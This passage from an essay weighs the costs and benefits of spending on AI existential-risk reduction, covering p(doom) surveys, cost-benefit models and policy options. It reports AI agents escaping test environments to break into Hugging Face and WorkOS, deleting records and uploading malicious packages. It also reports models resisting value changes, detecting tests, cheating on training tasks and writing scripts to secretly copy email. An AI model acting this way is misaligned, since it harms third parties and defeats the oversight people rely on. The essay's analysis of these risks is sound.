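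The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 draft. Jones measures the value of a life in years of consumption but spending in ten-year periods, so his formula compares the effect of ten years' spending with the cost of one. With both in years, 15.8 percent of GDP is the right amount to spend when the initial risk is 10 percent, rather than when it is 1 percent. At the baseline effectiveness, spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4 percent, and the best amount to spend would be zero in many more of the simulations.

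This makes the probability much more important than Jones suggests. In the survey of AI researchers that he cites, the median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. In the corrected calculation, optimal spending is still about 8 percent of GDP a year if the probability is 5 percent, but zero if it is 1 percent, the figure he presents as a cautious benchmark.

In slides from August 2025, Jones makes a more modest claim, that it is "straightforward to justify" spending a third of one percent of GDP, or $100 billion. With $3.3 quadrillion at stake, a year of such spending breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by about one in 33,000. If the risk is 1 percent, the spending would achieve less than half of that reduction under his baseline assumption about effectiveness. But his curve describes spending in the trillions, and the first $100 billion might achieve more than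 it implies, since people usually try the most promising measures first.

### Whether to build it at all

Jones assumes that companies will develop advanced AI regardless. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask whether society should want them to. They imagine a benevolent planner who can keep people in charge of an economy that grows by 1.75 percent a year, or hand it over to AI. Under AI, the economy might grow by 30 percent a year, but there is some chance that everyone dies at the moment of takeover. In their baseline case, the planner chooses AI only if that chance is below 0.28 percent.

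The threshold is so low because they put a ceiling on how good life can get. In the baseline, a person's wellbeing at any moment is:

wellbeing = 2 × (1 − 1 ÷ √*C*)

Here *C* is consumption as a multiple of the bare minimum for survival. At 100 times the minimum, wellbeing is 1.8, and no amount of growth can raise it above 2. People already close to the ceiling gain little from becoming richer, but they lose everything if they die. When Growiec and Prettner use a formula with no ceiling, the planner accepts up to a 45 percent chance of extinction. When they assume more risk aversion than in the baseline, the limit drops to about one in 87,000.

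The result also depends on how close to the ceiling people are today. The figures in Growiec and Prettner's tables imply that current consumption is about 47,000 times the minimum, which would mean an American could survive on roughly a dollar a year. If current consumption were 100 times the minimum, the same calculation would give a threshold of about 6 percent, and at ten times, about 20 percent. The 0.28 percent threshold is therefore a poor guide to how much risk a sensible government should accept, though even 6 percent is lower than many published estimates of p(doom).

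Growiec and Prettner's planner gains only faster growth from AI. Jones found in earlier work that medical progress could matter more. If AI only made people richer, fairly risk-averse people would accept at most about a 2 percent chance that it killed everyone. If it also halved death rates, they would accept about 25 percent, because they would be trading a risk of dying from causes such as cancer for a risk of dying from AI.

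Growiec and Prettner also ask how much consumption the planner would give up to make AI completely safe. They use the formula with no ceiling, which makes the planner more willing to take risks. To remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year forever. To remove a 1 percent chance of immediate extinction and a further 1 percent chance of extinction 50 years later, the planner would give up at least 10 percent.

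Growiec and Prettner present this last result as showing that even someone with a very low p(doom), such as the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who puts the figure below 0.01 percent, should support heavy spending. But the two 1 percent risks apply only once AI has taken over, and in the scenario matched to LeCun's estimate, a takeover has only a one in 200 chance. The planner is paying to remove a risk of about 2 percent, around 200 times LeCun's figure. Someone who shared his view would pay far less than 10 percent.

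These payments would also be for guaranteed safety, which nobody can provide. Growiec and Prettner call current underinvestment "colossal", but they estimate only how much safety would be worth. A cost-benefit test also requires an estimate of how much of the risk a given budget would remove, which they do not give.

### The price of everyone's life

All of these calculations use values based on what people pay to avoid small risks to themselves. The economist Danial Lashkari doubts that these values can be added up across people. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, slides prepared in response to Jones, he asks whether human extinction is the same as the death of every individual. Extinction could be worse, because it also ends everything people hoped to leave behind. But people may, in practice, pay far less to prevent it than the sum of the individual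 values.

*Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025) examines what the United States has paid to guard against asteroids. In 2022, NASA changed the path of a harmless asteroid to show that it could. Chevalier estimates that the programme has cost at most $3 billion and has halved the danger. She puts the original risk to the country at 2.4 in a million a year, so halving it removes a risk of 12 in a million over ten years. For 340 million Americans, that is about 4,100 lives saved, at a cost of roughly $750,000 each. Jones's model uses $7.5 million per life, since a 40-year-old will have fewer years left when the danger arrives.

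Her figure is probably too low. Nearly half the risk comes from asteroids that would destroy a single city, but the calculation treats them as if they would kill the whole population. Leaving them out raises the implied value to about $1.2 million per life, still far below Jones's.

If $750,000 is the right price, the loss falls to about $250 trillion and the case for AI safety spending weakens. To break even, the $75 billion programme then needs a yearly probability of catastrophe of about 1 in 1,500 if it reduces the risk by 45 percent, or 3 percent if it reduces the risk by 1 percent.

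Asteroid budgets probably don't show what people think extinction would cost. Chevalier cites a 2023 poll in which only 9 percent of Americans thought NASA should not defend the planet against asteroids. She suggests that voters may want much more protection but find very small probabilities hard to judge. A budget can also be low because other countries share the benefit, or because Congress expects no impact before the next election. If the asteroid budget is too low for any of these reasons, AI safety spending modeled on it would be too low as well.

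The usual values per life are also unsuited to large risks, as the Department of Transportation warns. If the yearly risk were one in 20,000 and spending cut it by 45 percent, each American would pay about $227 a year to remove a one-in-44,000 chance of death. That is close to the choices from which those values are estimated. Jones's one percent risk is far outside that range, so his larger figures are less reliable than the break-even result for a small risk, even though both use the same value per life.

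### Whether the money reduces the risk

Narayanan and Kapoor's objections to all forecasts of extinction also apply to these probabilities. Lashkari warns that the wording of survey questions can bias the answers. He quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, who complained that many questions in the survey Jones used took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Shulman and Thornley also rely partly on surveys, and they admit that small changes in wording had an implausibly large effect on the answers to an earlier survey.

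But the break-even formula can also run the other way, to show how much of the risk a budget would have to remove at each of several probabilities. With the $3.3 quadrillion loss, the results are:

| Yearly chance of extinction without the spending | $100 million a year | $10 billion a year | $75 billion a year | $300 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.003% | 0.3% | 2.3% | 9% |
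| 1 in 10,000 | 0.03% | 3% | 23% | 91% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% | 30% | Cannot break even | Cannot break even |
| 1 in a million | 3% | Cannot break even | Cannot break even | Cannot break even |

A small programme is worth trying under a wide range of beliefs about the risk. A person who thinks extinction has a one-in-100,000 chance each year should still approve an extra $100 million if it would remove a third of one percent of the risk. A programme that costs 1 percent of American GDP, or about $300 billion, is justified only if the probability is much higher and there is good evidence that the spending reduces the risk.

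Actual spending is near the bottom of this range. According to DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a 2025 article from The New York Times, the software engineer Stephen McAleese estimated that the world spent a little over $100 million on reducing existential risk from AI in 2024. He used databases of grants, so the figure probably misses much of what AI companies spend on safety staff. Even if the true total were ten times as large, it would be tiny compared with investment in AI, which Lashkari put at about 1 percent of American GDP in 2025. Governments were not making up the difference. Chevalier noted in September 2025 that Congress and the President had maintained funding for asteroid defence in their 2026 budgets but cut spending on AI risk.

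Low spending on AI safety is a reason to expect the next dollar to achieve more. In 2001, security officials could still buy reinforced cockpit doors, which did a lot of good for little money, and AI safety may have similar opportunities left. But $300 billion would be about 3,000 times McAleese's estimate of AI safety spending. Few people know how to do this research, so such a sudden increase might mostly raise their salaries and pay for weaker projects.

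Nobody has measured how much this work lowers the chance of a catastrophe. Jones's simplest calculation assumes that spending one percent more would lower the risk by at least one hundredth of one percent. He gives no evidence for that figure, and Lashkari puts two question marks over it. In Jones's simulations, spending a full year's GDP removes anywhere from none to 99 percent of the removable risk. In a forum discussion titled *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, a factor of more than 1,000), one commenter thought the summary of such an argument had left out the most important number, the risk reduction per dollar.

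Safety research has produced more limited results. Shulman and Thornley describe an AI system trained to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right-hand end of the stage. When researchers moved the coin, the system often kept heading right, so it had learned a different goal from the one they intended. Growiec and Prettner cite a 2024 study in which Anthropic's model Claude resisted changes to its values. This work is useful because developers can correct such faults only after someone has found them. But finding a fault in today's systems does not show how much safer a far more capable system will be.

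AI systems are also harder to test than airport security. Inspectors can send a fake bomb through a scanner and count how often the staff catch it, and the scanner works the same way on a real bomb. An AI system might behave well because it has detected the test, so a good result is weaker evidence than it is for a scanner. Shulman and Thornley mention simulated organisms that behaved differently under observation to avoid a penalty for reproducing.

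Growiec and Prettner are pessimistic about current methods. They report a consensus that training models on human ratings of their answers, a standard way of shaping chatbots' behavior, will not work for systems that outperform people at everything. If that is right, money spent on refining this method buys little protection against catastrophe, and research on alternatives is more valuable, provided that some alternative can work.

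Some safety work might even increase the risk. The forum commenter pointed out that people trying to reduce the danger often accuse one another of making it worse. For example, a technique for making AI follow instructions could also make it more profitable, which would attract investment and bring more powerful systems sooner. Lashkari raises a related problem with Jones's model, which treats safety spending as separate from AI development. Most of the measures researchers have proposed would also affect development, so their full cost includes any benefits of AI that they delay or prevent.

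Other countries' reactions could weaken the effect further. Chevalier expects that if rich countries pay for safety research, others may not fund their own. She worries more that if the United States restricts its own AI companies, poorer countries might respond by taking greater risks, because they have more to gain from quick growth. A safety technique that anyone can copy avoids part of this problem, since it can protect people even in countries whose governments paid nothing for it.

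Jones does not settle how the money should be spent. In his slides, he asks whether to slow down and invest in safety research, whether to concentrate on narrow systems such as those for medical research, and whether to tax AI chips to pay for safety work. A research grant costs little more than the money itself, but the losses from slowing down could far exceed any safety budget, because it would also delay treatments for people who are already ill.

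## The facts that separate the two cases: likelihood, recovery and the harm done by precautions

Mueller and Stewart had decades of terrorist attacks to count. The United States had recovered from even the worst of them, and most of the precautions had a price. Nobody has comparable evidence for AI catastrophe, and people disagree about how likely one is, whether anyone would get the chance to learn from the first one, and how much harm the precautions would do. Better evidence could narrow each of these disagreements, though some of it would be dangerous to collect.

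### What a p(doom) figure refers to

Clauset and Woodard fitted their curves to more than 13,000 deadly attacks, but for AI catastrophe there are only opinions, which range from almost zero to almost certain. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reports that Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, puts the chance of doom at 99.99 percent, Elon Musk puts it at around 20 percent, and Yann LeCun thinks it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, has said 10 to 20 percent, but he also told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

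These figures became much more widely known in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), publicly agreed with him. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within ten years at over 10 percent. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50 percent without giving a time span. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

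Williams's condition makes a large difference. Suppose someone accepts his 70 percent but thinks there is an 80 percent chance of regulation or a slowdown, which would cut the risk to 5 percent. Her overall p(doom) for the three years is then 18 percent, so quoting the 70 percent without the condition makes her sound almost four times as pessimistic as she is.

### What the surveys asked

People who take a survey at least all answer the same question. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes its latest round, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the views of a standing panel of experts surveyed in May and June 2026. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* covers a study of more than 270 experts by the MIT AI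 Risk Initiative. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* covers a poll of 50 Nordic researchers by the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet.

| Survey | Outcome | Deadline | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts (Portfolio) | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | Median 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, if AI progress is slow | AI causes the deaths of over 10% of all people within five years | 2050 | Median 1% |
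| Forecasting Research Institute, if AI progress is rapid | The same | 2050 | Median 5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | Median 62% |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative (NDTV) | Over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | Five years, without more safeguards | 10% |
| Svenska Dagbladet (Omni) | Extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control | 2050 | From "low" to 60–80%; some declined to estimate |

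Some of these outcomes are far less severe than human extinction. An event half as costly as 11 September would meet the MIT threshold, and an accident as deadly as the London bombings of 2005 would meet the 50-death threshold. In a headline about experts who see a 10 percent chance of AI catastrophe, "catastrophe" could therefore mean human extinction or a very expensive computer failure.

The AI Impacts survey comes closest to covering existential catastrophe. Its median answer doubled from 5 percent in 2023 to 10 percent in 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next. In the 2023 round, Grace and her colleagues found that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending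 on the wording. In 2024 the share was 51 percent.

The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got replies from about 10 percent of them. If the other 90 percent would have said 5 percent on average, the true mean would be about 6 percent instead of 18. Self-selected groups can give much higher answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a slightly altered version of the question to people attending a Harvard event on the subject, and their average answer beforehand was 50.5 percent. Selection could also lower the figure. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of this kind may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential. The latest round also probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, whose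 staff now publish less.

Wording also changes the answers to questions that have nothing to do with doom. The same researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they said 2098. People whose answers shift by 56 years when "task" becomes "occupation" have not thought hard enough about the subject for anyone to rely on the difference between 5 and 10 percent. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania notes that a quarter of the respondents put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1 percent or less and another quarter at 25 percent or more. He concludes that an outsider has no consensus to defer to.

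Most experts also don't name extinction as their first worry. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts for their three greatest concerns for the years to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, which only 27 percent picked, followed by the concentration of power at 24 percent.

The Forecasting Research Institute's figures are the easiest to use because they include both a death toll and a date. Spread evenly over the years to 2050, a 5 percent chance of catastrophe if AI progress is rapid is about one in 480 a year, and a 1 percent chance if progress is slow is about one in 2,400. Suppose the catastrophe killed a tenth of Americans, with each life valued at $10 million. A programme costing $75 billion a year that removed 45 percent of the risk would break even if the annual chance of catastrophe were about one in 2,000. It would easily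 be worth its cost if progress is rapid, but would fall just short if progress is slow. If it removed only 1 percent of the risk, it would not be worth its cost in either case. The experts' figures are therefore high enough to justify some large programmes, but only if those programmes are effective.

### Breaking the estimate into parts

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne try to estimate p(doom) from smaller judgements. They describe four ways humanity could survive. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy us, or governments might ban the research. If very powerful systems arrive, their goals might be harmless, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Doom requires all four protections to fail, so its probability is the product of their chances of failing, each estimated assuming the earlier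 ones have failed.

If each of the four protections has an even chance of failing, the chance that all of them fail is about 6 percent. At 80 percent each it is 41 percent, and at 20 percent it is one in 625. The method has the same weakness as Mueller's estimate of nuclear terrorism, because dividing one protection into two can lower the result. Cappelen and colleagues use their list mainly to shift the burden of proof. They think a sceptic should have to say which protection will hold, and why, instead of calling the danger speculative. That is fair as long as people who expect catastrophe also have to explain why the protections will fail. The list is also useful for sorting the evidence. For example, forecasts of AI progress bear on the scientific barriers, and the incidents of 2026 bear on whether people can detect and stop a system that misbehaves.

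### How the forecasts have fared

The waves of attacks that officials predicted after 11 September did not come, whereas AI forecasters seem to have underestimated progress. The Forecasting Research Institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating it. Researchers in the AI Impacts surveys have also repeatedly moved their forecasts earlier. In 2016 they expected an even chance of machines outdoing people at every task by 2061, and by the end of 2024 that date had moved to 2042. The 2016 forecast could still prove right, but people who keep revising in the same direction are probably reacting too slowly.

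So officials overestimated the number of capable terrorists, while experts have underestimated how capable AI would become. This difference makes it harder to hope that technical barriers will solve the problem, but it is much weaker evidence about the remaining protections. By the institute's figures, the chance of catastrophe by 2050 is 1 percent if progress is slow and 5 percent if it is rapid. Correcting for past underestimates of progress can therefore raise the risk at most fivefold, and the experts still think the catastrophe unlikely.

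Few forecasts of harm can be checked yet, but some soon will be. The institute's experts expected Americans to report $25 billion in losses from cybercrime in 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid, up from nearly $21 billion in 2025. They also put the chance of an event that causes 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031 at roughly 15 percent. If such forecasts prove accurate, the experts will have shown some skill at predicting damage as well as progress. Narayanan and Kapoor would still object that extinction is a different matter, but experts who had been badly wrong about smaller events would deserve little trust when they forecast extinction.

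### Agents that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI gave a cybersecurity exercise to many AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. The agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and data for other developers. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July. In its technical report, OpenAI described the agents' actions as an unintended by-product of trying to solve the exercise. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, which seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the scoring worked.

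Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own between July and September. All of them happened during tests in which its models had internet access by mistake. One model mistook a real business for a fictional target with a similar name, downloaded user data and deleted records. Another uploaded a malicious software package that real systems then installed.

A similar incident happened outside the big companies. A security researcher was testing ARTEX, an AI tool that looks for security holes, when it left its test environment and copied customer data from the American software company WorkOS. Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026) reports that the tool got in through an old internal application WorkOS had left open to the internet. The first confirmed access was on 25 October, and an employee noticed it on 30 October,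 after the downloads had finished. The researcher came forward, called it an accident and said the data had since been deleted.

These cases are good evidence about how well people control AI agents. The agents broke into other people's computers while pursuing ordinary tasks, and the people responsible sometimes failed to notice for days. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says the July agents also took over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure, which he calls a significant loss of control. But the published accounts describe people stopping the agents once they had found them, so this was much less than the lasting loss of control that would make a catastrophe. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review by an international group of scientists, judged that today's systems could not cause that lasting loss of control, as Axios notes.

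Al-Qaeda announced that it wanted a nuclear weapon but mostly lacked the means to get one. AI agents clearly have some of the means to do damage, but nobody has shown that any of them wanted to harm anyone, and Origo makes the same point about the WorkOS break-in. Still, a system would not need hostile aims to be dangerous, and the July agents did not need any to attack Hugging Face.

Incident counts are also hard to interpret. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, slightly above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. If the number of agents had doubled since March, the rate per agent would have fallen by almost half. More journalists were also looking for such stories.

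The sceptics' best argument is that many steps separate stolen data from 8.3 billion deaths. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, says that making a lethal virus depends on so many exact physical steps that an attempt would probably fail. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, answers that a much cleverer system could trick a person into doing the laboratory work. The research organisation RAND concluded that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons because of the safeguards on them, according to Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*. RAND added that this could change if militaries made AI part of the decision to launch. Coxon himself admits that he finds it very difficult to convey specific scenarios.

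Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that a claim nobody could disprove is closer to religion than to science. The claim that AI will kill everyone is hard to disprove before the event, but several of the claims it depends on are easier to test. The most informative measurement would be the number of serious unauthorised actions successive models take per million tasks, in settings they cannot distinguish from real use. If that rate falls towards zero as models become more capable, the case for alarm weakens a great deal. If it stays level or rises despite developers' attempts to reduce it, p(doom) figures of 10 percent will look less like guesses. Neither result would measure the chance of extinction, but either should change a reasonable person's estimate of it more than another survey would.

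### Whether there would be a second chance

People learn quickly from terrorist attacks. The passengers on the fourth plane on 11 September fought back within hours of the first hijacking, and airlines strengthened their cockpit doors soon afterwards. Even the nuclear explosion at Grand Central that Mueller and Stewart considered would have left a government, an economy and more than 300 million Americans able to prevent another.

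*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Wang, the founder of a data company, gives the clearest argument that AI is different from terrorism. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed, all working around the clock. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, the world would get a decade of AI development in a year. Each generation of systems would design the next, and people would have little time to check any of them. Developers normally make systems safe by testing them and fixing what fails, but they couldn't do that in the later stages of this process, because a test on that scale could itself be the disaster. They write that there "may be only one chance to get this right".

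When people have had only one try, they have sometimes insisted on very low odds of disaster. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some physicists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues report that Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. Hubinger's estimate of the risk from AI is more than 30,000 times that limit.

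Amodei gives a reason ordinary testing might fail without anyone noticing. Anthropic found that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell during some safety tests that it was being tested. When researchers altered the internal workings of a test model to make it treat the situation as real, it behaved worse. Amodei also doubts that well-behaved systems would restrain badly behaved ones, because the whole industry trains models in similar ways and they might all go wrong together.

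Amodei also gives an example of correction. In one experiment, Claude learned to cheat on its training tasks although its instructions forbade it, and then began to misbehave in other ways, apparently because it had come to see itself as a bad person. The researchers changed the instructions to say that cheating was welcome because it would help them find flaws in the tasks, and the wider misbehaviour stopped. Nobody would have guessed that remedy from theory, and the researchers found it through a failure that did no harm. Amodei thinks people who argue from first principles badly underestimate how often AI surprises them, and he rejects their claim that disaster is inevitable, or even probable.

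Whether there will be enough harmless failures depends partly on speed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through society over decades, leaving time to find and repair faults. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts also said faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time, and some expected smaller disasters to bring in protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. Yoshua Bengio, who pioneered the same methods as Hinton, has warned that AI may leave less time to respond than the decades climate change allowed, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

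Slow adoption is not safe in itself, though. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a gradual route to the same end. Companies and armies hand decisions to AI because their rivals do, and people lose the skills they would need to take the work back. Nobody ever sees a failure serious enough to make them stop, but after some years switching the systems off would deprive everyone of their livelihood. If this is right, people could give up control during the very decades that Narayanan and Kapoor count on.

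The longer a safeguard has to hold, the more likely it also is to fail at least once. Cappelen and colleagues consider a span of a few thousand years. Even if the chance of a fatal lapse in catching dangerous systems were only one in 1,000 each year, the chance of at least one lapse in 1,000 years would be 63 percent. But safeguards can improve over the centuries, as they have in aviation, so this problem is less serious than it may seem.

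The events of 2026 give some support to both sides. The first failures were survivable, and companies responded to them. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, and in September it announced a broader pause in work on its most capable models after another agent got round a restriction on its internet access. The Hindustan Times says AI companies call for slowing down but never seem to follow through, which is too harsh given these pauses. But the September incident came after the August pause, so the lessons from the earlier failures had not been enough, and the world would have to learn faster if it is to rely on small accidents to teach it.

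Three kinds of evidence would help settle the matter. Researchers could check whether the fixes they develop on one generation of models still work on the next, more capable one. They could measure how much AI speeds up AI research, since there is much less reason to fear a single irreversible failure if that effect levels off. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in 2025, in which those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. In an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers, reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 26 percent thought that AI could already improve itself with little human help, while 35 percent thought it would take between three and 25 years. Researchers disagree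 about whether this has already happened, so it needs to be measured better. To test for gradual dependence on AI, a bank or a hospital could turn off its AI systems for a day each year and see whether it still works.

### Tests can do harm too

The response to 11 September included both reinforced cockpit doors and the invasion of Iraq, which are too different for a single verdict on "precaution" to be useful. Proposals for AI differ just as widely. Research, testing and audits take money and staff time, and a government can drop them if they turn out to be pointless. They seem at first to carry almost no risk of causing harm themselves.

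The incidents of 2026 complicate that picture a little. The break-ins at Hugging Face, at the businesses in Anthropic's disclosures and at WorkOS all began with people testing what AI could do, and developers run such tests partly to find out whether a model is dangerous. Safety training may also have side effects. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspected but was not certain that the cause was training meant to make models resist hidden malicious instructions.

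None of this is a good reason to stop testing. The damage was small compared with what a dangerous model could do after release, and most of the remedies are routine, such as disconnecting test computers from the internet. Audits can also do harm by giving false reassurance, so a regulator should treat a passed test as weak evidence of safety.

### Pauses, bans and tracked chips

A pause does more harm, because it delays whatever good the next systems would do. If a single company pauses, its loss is mostly commercial, and it can resume when it likes. A ban that binds everyone is much harder to design. Cappelen and colleagues note that it would have to last thousands of years to keep humanity safe without other measures, and that a ban on systems above a certain level would have a fuzzy boundary. Drawing a clearer line would mean banning all machine learning, or even programming languages,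 which would make the ban easier to enforce but take away more of what people already use.

Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium for a different reason. Armed forces want the abilities, such as hacking, that would trigger the pause, and without a way to verify compliance, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They are probably right about unverified agreements between rivals, but that doesn't make every restriction hopeless. In September 2026, Finland and Norway proposed a legal ban on marketing systems that fail safety tests, which a country can enforce within its own borders. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave an even chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would block the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

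Verification requires some surveillance. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips much as they treat enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence for each sale, inspectors would visit data centres, and cameras that reveal tampering would confirm that the chips were still there. Chips could also estimate their location and disable themselves if someone smuggled them abroad. Watching a few thousand tonnes of machinery in large buildings is far less intrusive than reading everyone's messages, which makes AI easier to police than terrorism in this respect. But Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest spying on rival companies through their employees' phones and workplace chat, and collecting information on the professional activities of individual scientists. Those measures would affect people who have done nothing wrong, and a government that got used to them might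 be slow to give them up.

### Sabotage as deterrence

*Superintelligence Strategy* comes closest to preventive war in its plan for dealing with rival states. A country racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, could lose control of it and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect the country's rivals to disable the project before it succeeds. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already describes the position of the great powers.

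The rivals could begin with espionage, then secretly degrade the system's training, then openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's power or cooling. Missile strikes on the building would come next, though Hendrycks and colleagues think these are probably unnecessary, and the last step would be wider hostilities. The hope is that nobody starts the race because everyone knows about these steps. To keep the standoff stable, countries would put data centres far from cities, agree not to fortify them and allow inspections.

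Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in Time in 2023 that countries should be ready to use air strikes to destroy data centres that break an agreed limit. He was at least describing how to enforce an agreement. The deterrence plan requires no agreement, and a country can expect an attack "if any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk". The Bush administration's 2002 strategy also allowed an attack based on one country's belief about a threat, and the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 on the false belief that the country had weapons of mass destruction.

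The plan improves on the 2002 strategy in some ways. The threat is mutual, so each side has reason to consider how its own rule would look to the other side. Large data centres are easier to find than a few hidden canisters. The plan also starts with the least violent measures, so the response can be proportionate to the danger.

It is less clear that the threat would deter anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so a victim may not notice sabotage. This makes the saboteur safer, but attacks can't deter a country that never notices them. Worse, a country may blame a rival for a run that failed by itself. The plan also depends on spotting a dangerous project in time, which gets harder if later systems need fewer chips.

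An invented example shows how much the danger of escalation matters. Suppose a strike on a data centre would halve the chance that a project kills all 8.3 billion people, but would have a 2 percent chance of starting a nuclear war that kills five billion. The expected death toll from the war is 100 million, so the strike would be expected to save more lives than it takes only if the project's chance of killing everyone is above 2.4 percent. If that chance were one percent, an official who treated it as a certainty would still order the strike, which would be expected to kill more than twice as many people as it saved. The threshold would be higher if the strike only delayed the project.

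Hendrycks and colleagues put the risk far above one percent, calling loss of control "highly likely and the default" if a country lets AI research run itself at full speed. Anyone who believes that will think the threshold easy to meet. But their confidence rests on the same contested evidence about likelihood and recovery, and justifying force takes far more evidence than justifying research or audits. No one can test whether a missile strike on a Chinese or American data centre would lead to war. Verification is much easier to study, because governments could set up practice inspections in which one team tries to hide a large training run and another tries to find it. If the inspectors nearly always succeeded, countries could enforce a limit with far less reason to attack one another, and much of the case for sabotage would disappear. If they often failed, a treaty would be weak, but so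 would deterrence, because countries could not sabotage training runs they had failed to find.

### Limited rules first

Amodei wants governments to "intervene as surgically as possible". He is willing to have his own company pay heavily to reduce a danger that may not be real, but he argues that laws are different because they impose costs on people who do not believe in the danger and might be right. Rules for a fast-changing technology also tend to backfire, and required tests that improve nothing would make later safety laws look silly. He thinks that treating no action as too extreme when humanity is at stake mostly produces a backlash.

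He would therefore begin with transparency. Anthropic supported laws in California and New York that exempt smaller firms and require the largest AI developers to disclose their safety practices. If the disclosures show that the danger is serious, legislators can write stronger rules aimed at that problem. This approach is close to Sunstein's advice to keep options open.

The weakness of Amodei's policy is that the evidence may not come before an irreversible failure. The policy also relies heavily on companies to report on themselves. It makes sense if small failures come first, as they have so far.

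Amodei's position has changed since then, as his argument allows. In September 2026, after the summer's incidents, he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies and for coordination on the pace of development. These measures go well beyond transparency but fall far short of sabotage. His earlier essay didn't specify how strong the evidence had to be to justify such measures, so critics can say that he changed his position too late or for commercial reasons, and nobody can check whether they are right. Governments could set the standard in advance, as Kent wanted for physics experiments. For example, they could decide now that if a model evades its developer's monitoring for a week in a realistic trial, it can't be sold until an outside team finds out why.
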